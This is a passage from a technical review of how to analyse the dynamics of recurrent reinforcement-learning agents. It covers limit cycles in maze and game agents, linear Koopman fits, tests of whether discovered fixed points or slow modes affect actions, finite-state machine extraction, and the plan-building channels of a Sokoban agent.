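If a trajectory repeats every T steps, each state h* on it is a fixed point of the T-step map S, so S(h*) = h*. The analyst can find such a state by minimising ½‖S(h) − h‖². The Jacobian of S is the product of the one-step Jacobians along the path, with the latest on the left. Its eigenvalues show how much a small deviation grows or shrinks each period. The same method works for the joint map, applied T times to (s, h).

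The one-unit agent, h' = tanh(2h + x), shows why this matters. If x is held at +1 or at −1, the agent has only one fixed point, so analysing each input separately suggests that it has no lasting memory. But if the inputs alternate between +1 and −1, the two-step map has three fixed points. Measured just before each +1, they are:

| State before +1 | State after +1 | Slope over two steps | Type |
|---|---|---|---|
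| 0.750 | 0.987 | 0.05 | Stable |
| −0.329 | 0.329 | 3.2 | Unstable |
| −0.987 | −0.750 | 0.05 | Stable |

The agent can therefore store one bit by staying on the upper or the lower of two repeating trajectories. An unstable repeating trajectory separates them, just as the unstable fixed point at zero separates the agent's memories when x = 0.

### Loops in mazes and video games

Li and colleagues looked for repeating trajectories in agents that solve the same maze or game level several times in a row. Whenever the agent reaches the goal, its position returns to the start, but its hidden state carries over. The agent can therefore use what it learned in earlier episodes to find a shorter route.

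The mazes are 10-by-10 grids with obstacles on about 30% of the squares, and the agent sees only the 3-by-3 area around it. The games come from Procgen, a benchmark of arcade-style games with automatically generated levels, which the agent sees as images. The agents are simple recurrent networks, GRUs and Mamba models. The researchers trained some with PPO, a common gradient-based reinforcement learning method, and others with evolution strategies, which make random changes to the weights and move towards those that score better.

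After a few episodes in a new maze or level, the agents settled into a routine, and their hidden states traced a closed loop once per episode. Examples from eight Procgen games show such loops for all three kinds of network. The state at the end of a loop was typically about 10⁻⁵ from the state at its start. As with a small q, this small distance does not guarantee an exact cycle nearby.

To test whether the loops attract nearby states, Li and colleagues started two copies of the system a tiny distance apart and measured how the distance δ changed over K = 1,000 steps. Their Lyapunov indicator is the average of log(δ_next/δ) over these steps, which is negative if the copies approach each other and positive if they move apart. The indicator was mostly negative for trained agents in the three combinations they report: a GRU trained with evolution strategies in mazes, and a GRU and a Mamba network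 trained with PPO on the game Jumper. It was positive for untrained networks.

The sign of this indicator is more informative than its size. The sum of the logarithms depends only on the first and last distances, because those in between cancel. In 32-bit arithmetic, a deviation of 10⁻⁴ may shrink only to about 10⁻⁷ before rounding errors dominate. The indicator is then about −0.007, whether the deviation shrank in 20 steps or 900. A negative value can also occur for either a cycle or a stable fixed point, so the evidence for a cycle comes from the closed path.

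Li and colleagues also added random noise to the hidden state. In mazes and most of the games they tested, the state soon returned to its loop. In Bossfight and Bigfish it often took much longer, although it partly recovered in some levels. These games contain enemies, projectiles or fish that move on their own, and the agent has to keep reacting to them, so the observations repeat less closely from one episode to the next.

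### Where the rhythm comes from

Li and colleagues attribute the loops partly to the resets, which return the agent to the same start each time. An agent with a settled route therefore receives the same observations in every episode. If the network gradually forgets its earlier state, these repeating inputs lead it into a repeating trajectory.

They prove this by assuming contraction, the strong condition of Banach's theorem, under which every update brings any two states closer by at least some fixed proportion. The condition must hold for every input, using the same measure of distance, in a region that the hidden state never leaves. The one-period map S then has exactly one fixed point in the region, and every state there converges to the repeating trajectory through that point.

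The proof is sound, but the paper's direct evidence that trained agents meet the condition is weak. The researchers computed the eigenvalues of the Jacobian of tanh(Wh + b) − h at 50 consecutive states from one GRU maze agent, and all had negative real parts. This formula ignores the inputs and the GRU's gates. Negative real parts also show stability only in continuous time. For a network that updates in steps, they show only that each eigenvalue λ of the Jacobian of tanh(Wh + b) has a real part below 1. A λ of −1.5 passes this test, although it makes deviations grow by half at every step.

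Using the correct eigenvalues at each step would not be enough either, because a deviation can grow under alternating Jacobians even if each has only zero eigenvalues. A better test would be to multiply the GRU's Jacobians along the whole loop, computed with the real inputs, and find the eigenvalues of the product. If all are below 1 in magnitude, the loop attracts nearby states as long as small deviations do not change the agent's moves.

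The Lyapunov and noise tests partly make up for this because they follow the real networks. They make it likely that many of the loops attract nearby states. It is less clear how much of this the agents learned, because the resets impose a repeating pattern that any network that forgets its past will follow. Mamba, which has one fixed point under a constant input, also has one repeating trajectory under repeating inputs if every part of its state decays, whether or not it has been trained. The same is true of a tanh network with small enough random weights. The positive Lyapunov values for untrained networks may therefore depend on the scale of their weights. In the untrained Mamba agent, the divergence probably came through the environment, when a small deviation changed an action and therefore the later observations.

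How a loop's timing responds to a push can help show where its rhythm comes from. If a system generates its own smooth rhythm, a push along its direction of movement can shift the timing permanently. Rush and colleagues saw such pushes make their walking robot's steps come earlier or later. If an outside clock sets the rhythm, the shift fades. In the maze, the agent's own moves determine when the reset comes, so a small deviation can change the timing only if it changes a move.

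Li and colleagues argue that resets alone do not explain the loops, because a real loop has to produce the actions that bring about its own observations. They test this with an action-consistency filter:

1. Record the observations and actions of a trained agent over one settled episode.
2. Start the network from 100,000 random hidden states and replay the observations repeatedly for 1,000 steps.
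3. Discard trajectories that do not return to their starting point after one more period.
4. Keep only those that produce the recorded action at every step.

Most of the repeating trajectories failed the last step. These trajectories exist only while the analyst replays the observations, because the agent's own actions would lead it somewhere else. Li and colleagues call them ghost orbits, but they are unrelated to the ghosts that a fixed-point search can find. The trajectories that passed formed a few tight clusters.

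This test is useful because if the environment is deterministic and every action matches the recording, the observations will match too, so the trajectory is a true cycle of the joint system. But passing is weak evidence of a special learned structure, because the recording comes from a trained agent that was already repeating its route. Li and colleagues report that random networks had no such cycles, which we should expect, since a network choosing at random among four moves has about a one-in-a-million chance of matching a ten-step route.

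The ghost orbits also limit how far the theorem applies. Within a contracting region, one series of inputs has only one repeating trajectory, yet the researchers found many, so the network cannot be contracting across the whole area they sampled. At most, each trajectory has its own contracting region.

Li and colleagues studied only tasks with repeated episodes. They note that agents in continuing tasks might instead settle at fixed points or behave chaotically. Periodic motion is also possible in continuing tasks. *Worrisome Properties of Neural Network Controllers and Their Symbolic Representations* (2023) proves that an inverted pendulum under certain trained controllers has periodic orbits, in which the same motion repeats indefinitely.

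### What the loops encode

Li and colleagues also found that similar routes have similar loops. They converted each route into an image that is brightest along the route and fades with distance from it, and summarised each loop by its average hidden state. They compared the two using canonical correlation analysis, which finds pairs of directions, one in each data set, that vary together. The first ten pairs each had a correlation above 0.7. The distances between routes also correlated with the distances between loops, at 0.95 for a Mamba agent in mazes and 0.75 for a GRU agent in Jumper.

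As a control, the researchers generated random hidden states that would produce the same actions. The correlations collapsed after three pairs of directions, so the actions alone do not explain the match. But these states were random noise drawn anew at each step, so they carried no memory of earlier observations. An untrained recurrent network that receives the real observations would be a stricter control, because its hidden states would retain some of those observations, which differ between routes. Hennig and colleagues could decode beliefs from random networks for much the same reason.

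The state-injection test gives stronger evidence that the agent uses this information. A GRU agent in a new maze usually needs about 250 steps to explore and settle on a route. The researchers instead started it with a hidden state from a loop that had already settled in that maze, and varied which parts of the state they kept:

| Hidden state at the start | Typical steps to settle |
|---|---|
| Ordinary start | 250 |
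| Full state from the settled loop | 50 |
| Only the directions most correlated with the route; the rest random | 50 |
| Those directions random; the rest kept | 250 |

The hidden state therefore encodes the route, and the agent reads it from these directions. This does not show that the agent needs a limit cycle, because a state that stored the route at a fixed point, or in a slowly fading form, could shorten the search just as much. The researchers tested only the GRU maze agents trained with evolution strategies.

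### Fitting a linear model to behaviour

If an analyst can't access the update map, one alternative is to fit a simpler model to recordings of the agent. Redman (2026), in *Interpreting Reinforcement Learning Model Behavior via Koopman with Control*, does this using only the states of the environment and the agent's actions. The idea behind Koopman theory is that a nonlinear system can become linear when described by enough functions of its state. Redman combines the state with time-delayed copies of it in a vector z and fits

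z' = Az + Bu

where u indicates the action. (Here A and B are fitted matrices, not slopes of the network.) The largest eigenvalue magnitude of A serves as a measure of stability. The second measure is the rank of the controllability matrix [B, AB, A²B, …], the number of independent directions in which actions can move z.

Redman trained 25 agents with PPO and 25 with A2C, a simpler method, on each of three control tasks. In CartPole, where the agent balances a pole on a cart, the A2C agents' reward changed little over the first 1,000 training epochs. Late in this period, however, the fitted model's largest eigenvalue fell and its controllability rank rose, showing a change in behaviour that the reward did not yet reflect. The reward began to rise with further training and was much higher by epoch 1,600.

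In LunarLander, where the agent lands a spacecraft, better agents also had smaller eigenvalues and higher ranks. The largest eigenvalue fell too as agents improved at Acrobot, where they swing a two-link arm above a line. Redman interprets the fall as a sign of greater stability in CartPole and LunarLander, but in Acrobot as a sign of the brief, unsteady motion needed to throw the arm upwards. An analyst therefore has to know what the task requires to judge from the eigenvalue whether an agent is improving.

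It can also be unclear which system the eigenvalues describe. Take the pole example with k = 0.3, and suppose the analyst records the lean s and treats h as the action. Two models fit the data perfectly:

s_next = 1.1s − 0.3h

s_next = 1.6s − 0.85s_previous

The first model has an eigenvalue of 1.1 and describes the pole without the agent. The second has eigenvalues of magnitude 0.92 and describes the pole and agent together. A fit that includes both actions and past states could return either model or a mixture. If the actions contain some randomness, the fit tends toward the first model, because the pole's past leans cannot predict the random part. An analyst who wants the stability of the agent and environment together should therefore leave the actions out of the fit.

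Redman's agents choose each action from the current observation, which in these tasks includes the full state, so the study does not test memory. *Analyzing the Dynamics of WSBM-based Echo State Networks using InputDSA* (2026) fits the same type of model to the hidden states of reservoir networks, whose recurrent weights stay fixed during training. The model's inputs are the current observation and the previous action and reward. The paper then compares the fitted models to measure how similar the networks' dynamics are.

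Such a fit can estimate how quickly an agent's hidden state decays, but it can miss how the agent stores a choice. Because it is a linear recurrence, it can't represent the one-unit agent's two separate memories, which a search using the update map finds easily.

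## Testing whether the agent uses the structure found

An analyst can measure a slow direction correctly even though it has no effect on what the agent does. The smallest example has two units that do not influence each other, with

J = [[0.99, 0], [0, 0.5]]

and a readout that sees only the second unit. Suppose a cue moves both units by 1:

| Steps after the cue | 0 | 1 | 10 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
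| First unit | 1 | 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.37 |
| Second unit | 1 | 0.5 | 0.001 | below 10⁻³⁰ |

The first unit has a time constant of 99.5 steps, so its eigenvalue suggests a memory of about 100 steps. But the readout doesn't depend on this unit, because the factor w·r in the formula λᵏ(w·r)(ℓ·BΔx) is zero for the slow mode. The analyst could set the unit to any value without changing any action.

This conclusion holds only while J stays the same. Suppose the observation at a T-maze junction opens a gate and changes the lower-left entry of J from 0 to 1, so that the first unit feeds the second. After 50 corridor squares, the first unit still contains 0.61. The second unit receives this value at the junction, so the agent can turn the correct way. An analyst who looked only at the corridor would dismiss a memory that the agent needs.

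A reviewer can apply five checks to find out whether the agent uses a reported structure. The first two need only the trained agent and recorded episodes, the third needs new runs of the agent, and the last two need other networks.

### Compare the linear prediction with real trajectories

One test starts the network and its linear approximation from the same recorded state, gives both the same recorded inputs, and runs them for as long as the memory has to last. It then compares their states and the scores the readout gives each action.

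A small error after one step is weak evidence. Along a direction with λ = 0.99, assuming that a deviation never changes gives an error of only 1% after one step, but overestimates the deviation by a factor of 2.7 after 100 steps.

The approximation fails this check if it predicts the next state well but gives the wrong action at the end of the delay. The linearised sentiment LSTM failed this way, so its line attractor does not fully explain its decisions.

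The reviewer can also test which modes the prediction needs. Maheswaranathan, Williams and colleagues (2019), in *Universality and individuality in neural dynamics across large populations of recurrent networks*, did this for networks that had to add up one of two noisy inputs and ignore the other. A single input of 1 should raise the total by 1. They gave this input to the linearised networks, then removed modes one at a time, starting with those with the smallest eigenvalues, and recalculated the total. Networks without gates needed only one mode, with an eigenvalue close to 1. GRUs and LSTMs spread the sum over many modes. Any difference between the full linear system's total and 1 showed how much the network relied on nonlinear effects.

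### Measure how far the fixed points lie from visited states

One can compute the distance from each recorded state to the nearest fixed point and compare it with the typical distance between two recorded states. The calculation should use all the dimensions of the hidden state, because in a two-dimensional plot a trajectory can appear to pass through a fixed point that is far away.

Tolmachev and Engel (2025) made a similar comparison in *Single-unit activations confer inductive biases for emergent circuit solutions to cognitive tasks*. They computed the fixed points of their networks under 50 combinations of inputs and compared them with the network's state at the last step of each trial. The final states had much the same layout as the stable fixed points, which is good evidence that the networks were approaching them. The inputs in these tasks stay constant long enough for the networks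 to do so. In an agent whose observation changes every five steps, a mode with a time constant of 20 steps covers only 22% of the distance to its fixed point before that point moves.

A fixed point fails this check if the agent never comes close to it and never slows down. But a distant fixed point can still matter if the state circles around it. Its eigenvalues should then predict how fast the state circles, as they did in Sussillo and Barak's sine-wave network and in the ones Maheswaranathan and colleagues trained. A claim that a fixed point in the middle of a robot's gait cycle produces the gait needs a similar match with the robot's stepping frequency.

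### Push the state along and across the slow directions

This check tests directly whether the agent uses the memory:

1. Choose a moment between the cue and the action, and add a deviation of size d along the slow right eigenvector r. Keep d within the range over which the state normally varies in that direction.
2. Predict the change in the difference between two actions' scores k steps later, which is dλᵏ(w·r).
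3. Repeat with a push of the same size across the slow direction, chosen so that ℓ·Δh = 0 and none of it enters the slow mode.
4. Do all this once with the recorded observations replayed, and once with the environment responding to the agent.

Comparing scores is better than waiting for the action to change. With λ = 0.98, w·r = 0.5 and d = 0.4, the predicted change in score after 20 steps is 0.13. If an agent samples one of two actions with probabilities set by their scores, this would raise the probability of one action from 50% to only 53%. An agent that always takes the higher-scoring action would usually not change its choice.

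If the push along r does not change the scores at any point where the agent has to act, the memory is unused, as in the two-unit example. If pushes across r have just as much effect after the same delay, the analyst has probably identified the wrong direction. If the push changes the scores during the replay but not in the live environment, the agent may be able to observe the fact again, which would make its memory of it redundant.

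If a memory is stored in separate attractors, a push should change it only if it moves the state across the boundary between them. In the corridor, the one-unit agent stores "right" at 0.9575, and the boundary is at zero. The state should therefore return to 0.9575 after a push of −0.9, but a push of −1 should make the agent turn left.

Rush and colleagues pushed the hidden state of a walking robot, and Li and colleagues started maze agents from states that had already settled. Both experiments show that certain directions affect behaviour, but neither group chose its directions from the eigenvectors at a fixed point, so the experiments don't test a fixed-point account.

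### Repeat the analysis on untrained networks

Some structure comes with the architecture. If an LSTM's forget gates start near 0.99, its cells have time constants of about 100 steps before training. The reviewer should therefore run the same search, with the same held input and tolerance, on networks with random weights. Networks with the trained weights shuffled are a useful second control, because they keep the sizes of the weights but lose their arrangement. The finding fails if these networks have similar fixed points or just as many slow modes.

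Fixed points may pass this check more easily than descriptions of the network's activity. Maheswaranathan and colleagues measured how well a linear transformation could map one network's activity onto another's. On average, trained networks with ReLU units were more similar to untrained ReLU networks than to trained tanh networks. A comparison of activity can therefore reflect the type of unit more than what the network learned.

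Tolmachev and Engel found that the activity of tanh and ReLU networks already differed with random weights, and that training increased the difference. Before training, the layout of fixed points was largely the same in both kinds of network, because in a random network it reflects only the inputs. A layout that appears only after training is therefore better evidence that the network has learned something.

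Neither control shows that the structure serves memory in particular. To test this, an analyst could train a second agent on the same maze with the goal always visible. If this agent has the same slow directions, the need to remember the goal did not produce them. Hennig and colleagues found that random networks can also support an accurate readout of beliefs, so the same controls apply to readouts.

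### Repeat it on other seeds and architectures

Training runs that differ only in their random seed can produce different solutions. If a feature appears in some of these networks but not in others that perform equally well, the task does not require it. Knowing about the feature can still be valuable if one of the networks that has it is the agent someone plans to deploy.

A few seeds give only a rough estimate of how common a feature is. If all five networks in a study have it, up to 45% of all such networks could lack it, at 95% confidence. If all 30 networks in a study have it, that limit falls to about 10%.

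Maheswaranathan and colleagues trained 2,880 networks on each of three tasks, using 30 seeds for each combination of four architectures, two types of unit, three sizes and four strengths of regularisation. For the three-bit flip-flop, the researchers started each network near each fixed point 100 times and recorded which fixed point it reached. The resulting graphs of the routes between fixed points were very similar across architectures, but the shape of the activity differed between architectures and between types of unit.

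This agreement has limits. The researchers left out networks without the most common number of fixed points. These were less than 10% of the total but the most likely to disagree. In the adding task, the arrangement of fixed points also differed between ReLU and tanh networks. Gated networks had many more eigenvalues near 1 than ungated ones for the same task, so the number of slow modes can't be used to tell whether a GRU agent remembers more than an ungated one.

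Tolmachev and Engel argue that two networks can have identical routes between fixed points without being equivalent. They trained 600 networks with ReLU, sigmoid or tanh units. In half of the networks, each unit could either only excite or only inhibit others. In the main task, a network receives two stimuli, called motion and colour, and a context cue indicates which one to judge as left or right. They analysed the 50 best networks for each of the six combinations of unit type and restriction.

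In ReLU and sigmoid networks, the stable fixed points for each context gathered at two ends, one for each choice. In tanh networks, they spread out over a sheet, so the network still represented much of the irrelevant stimulus. To find the cause, Tolmachev and Engel fitted a much smaller network to the activity and outputs of each of the ten best networks of each type. In the ReLU and sigmoid networks, the context cue inhibited the units that represented the irrelevant stimulus. In the tanh networks, it drove those units to the flat top of their activation curve, where more input had no effect.

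The two mechanisms, inhibition and saturation, lead to different predictions for irrelevant stimuli stronger than any in training. Such a stimulus should eventually overcome inhibition, but it should barely change the output of a saturated tanh unit. The simulations confirmed both predictions. This test is more demanding than reproducing familiar behaviour, because the networks could not have learned these responses during training.

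Solutions also vary more on some tasks than on others. Huang, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring and Controlling Solution Degeneracy across Task-Trained Recurrent Neural Networks*, trained 3,400 ungated tanh networks on four tasks, with 50 networks in each condition. To compare dynamics, they fitted a linear model to each network's activity and measured how different the models were after the best possible rotation. They also tested each network on trials or delays twice as long as those in training. The results were:

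| As this increases | Dynamics | Weights | Behaviour on longer trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task complexity | More alike | Less alike | More alike |
| How much training reshapes the network's internal features | More alike | Less alike | Less alike |
| Network size | More alike | More alike | More alike |
| Pressure towards simpler weights | More alike | More alike | More alike |

The first row shows that separately trained networks differ most on simple tasks, where fixed-point analysis is easiest to apply, so an analyst needs more seeds for those tasks. The second row shows that networks with similar dynamics during training can still behave differently on longer trials. Using larger networks does not reliably reduce the variation between them. Huang and colleagues had to adjust training so that larger networks changed their internal features as much as smaller ones did, and without this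 adjustment, larger networks can end up with more varied dynamics.

In one of their experiments, a network that had to report which of two stimuli was larger developed additional line attractors when it also had to report the size of the difference. An attractor in an agent trained with auxiliary tasks may therefore serve an auxiliary prediction rather than the choice of actions. Pushing the agent's state would help show which one it serves.

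*Charting and navigating the space of solutions for recurrent neural networks* (2021) found qualitatively different solutions among networks with identical training settings, although the solutions fell into only a handful of types. *Multiple mechanisms of rhythm switching in recurrent neural networks* also reports several internal structures for the same task and loss, and recommends statistical tests across independent runs. These networks all learned from correct outputs, not rewards. No comparable survey covers agents whose actions change their observations, but there is little reason to expect agents to vary less.

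Success on a memory task is not in itself evidence that a network uses an attractor. *Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks* (2025) trained networks one after another and penalised each for activity that a linear map could predict from the earlier networks' activity. The resulting networks solved standard memory tasks without fixed-point attractors or slow manifolds, keeping the information in activity that changed over time. Some did better than ordinary networks under difficult new conditions. Ordinary training tends not to find these solutions.

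The number of fixed points is even less informative when the tasks differ. Unstable fixed points accompanied fragile walking in Rush and colleagues' robots but better decisions in Kumar and colleagues' agents. Counts are worth comparing only between networks that do the same task, with the input held at the same value and the same search used to find the fixed points.

### Linear probes

A linear probe, like the readout Hennig and colleagues fitted to recover beliefs, explains more than fixed points do about which facts the state represents. This is especially true when observations change too quickly for the state to settle, as they do for the home-searching agents of Ye and colleagues.

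A probe can recover a fact from the network's state, as it would recover the cue for 100 steps in the two-unit example, but it does not show how the network maintains the fact or whether the fact affects an action. The analyst can test whether the network uses the fact by pushing the state along the probe's direction. However, that direction may include units that merely correlate with the fact, so a weak effect is hard to interpret.

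### Extracting a finite-state machine

Another approach replaces the continuous hidden state with a finite set of states. Koul, Fern and Greydanus (2018), in *Learning Finite State Representations of Recurrent Policy Networks*, trained one small network to compress an agent's hidden states into codes of −1, 0 and 1, and another to do the same for its observations. They inserted both into the agent and, where performance fell, trained it further to match its original action probabilities. They then ran the agent, listed every transition between codes, and merged equivalent states. The result is a Moore machine, a finite-state machine in which each state specifies an action.

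The first tests used agents whose correct machine was known. One task required only the current observation, another required the agent to count steps without any useful observations, and a third required both. The discrete agents performed perfectly in almost every case, and the worst scored 98%. For Pong, a perfect policy needed only three memory states and ten observations.

Danesh, Koul and colleagues (2020), in *Re-understanding Finite-State Representations of Recurrent Policy Networks*, criticise the merging step. In the small Pong machine, a single state covered moments of the game that a person would consider unrelated, which made the machine hard to interpret. They instead kept the full machine, collapsed sequences with no branches, and examined the decision points, where the next state depends on the observation.

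In Bowling, only 5 of 630 states were decision points. In Pong, the agent chose between three loops at the start of each round, based on a tiny difference in the ball's starting position between odd and even rounds. Danesh and colleagues then removed branches one at a time and checked the score. In all seven Atari games, they could remove every decision point without lowering the score, leaving a fixed sequence of actions that did not depend on the screen.

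Such a sequence could succeed because these games were deterministic. In the randomised LunarLander task, the same pruning left 184 of 195 decision points in one machine and 230 of 249 in another. In preliminary tests on randomised Atari games, different episodes passed through mostly separate states, and the machines were too large to interpret.

The Pong result also shows a limit of pushing the hidden state. Even if a push changes the agent's actions, the agent may not need the information that the push altered. To test whether the agent needs that information, the analyst has to remove it and measure the reward.

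A finite-state machine explains more than fixed points when an agent counts steps or runs through a long routine, because the state is always moving and the machine shows the whole sequence with its actions. It is less useful for graded memories, which it has to divide into arbitrary steps, and it may miss a slow drift until the code changes. It also contains only transitions from recorded episodes, so it cannot show what would happen in a longer corridor. The eigenvalues at a fixed point can help predict that.

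### Reading a plan from the weights

In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) give perhaps the most detailed account of how a recurrent agent works. Their agent plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets but cannot pull them, so a wrong push may make the level unsolvable. The network has three convolutional LSTM layers, which apply the same small tables of weights, called kernels, at every square of the board. Each layer has 32 channels, each a grid of activity that matches the board. The network runs through its layers three times before every move.

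Taufeeque and colleagues inspected all 96 channels and found that 59 of them store the agent's plan. High activity at a square in a "box right" channel, for example, means that the agent intends to push a box right when it reaches that square. The kernels that connect these channels build the plan:

1. Kernels that detect boxes, targets and the agent start short pieces of path beside them.
2. Other kernels extend each piece square by square, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets.
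3. Walls and other obstacles produce negative activity, which spreads back along a path and erases it.
4. If two directions compete at one square, each inhibits the other until the stronger one wins.

To test whether the agent uses these channels, the researchers erased their stored values at each step and let the network recompute them from the current observation. This removes long-term memory but keeps the activity closer to normal than setting it to zero would. Erasing the 59 path channels lowered the share of levels solved by 57.6%, while erasing the other 37 lowered it by 10.5%. Erasing 37 randomly selected path channels lowered it by 41.3%, so the number of channels erased does not fully explain the difference.

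Taufeeque and colleagues also edited the channels to make the agent take a different action. Editing the box channels worked in 86.3% of cases, compared with 82.5% for linear probes from earlier work. For the agent's own movements, the figures were 53.2% and 20.7%. Both are lower partly because these movements matter only when the agent is not pushing a box. They think the probes did worse because they gave weight to channels that correlate with the plan without causing the moves.

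Multiplying the weights in the path-extending kernels by 1.4 allowed the agent, which had trained only on 10-by-10 boards, to solve a 40-by-40 level. The main analysis covers a single network, but four others trained separately had similar path channels and kernels.

Fixed points alone would not have revealed this algorithm. On a 10-by-10 board, the agent's full state has 19,200 numbers, and every arrangement of boxes has its own fixed points. A list of these points might show where plans settle, but not that the network builds plans from both ends. The weight-level account explains more because it describes what each part of the state means and how the network computes it. However, this account depends on the convolutional design, which ties each unit to a square of the board. The units of an ordinary GRU have no such link, and even in this network 21 channels remained uninterpreted.

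The two methods could still be combined. Earlier research found that the agent solves 4.7% more levels if it receives the first observation ten times before moving. Held-input analysis also repeats one observation, so the plan may be approaching a fixed point during this time. Eigenvalues near that point could show how quickly a plan settles, and a level with two equally good paths might have two attractors with a saddle between them. Taufeeque and colleagues did not check either possibility. They edited individual channels, so whether slow directions carry the plan remains untested.
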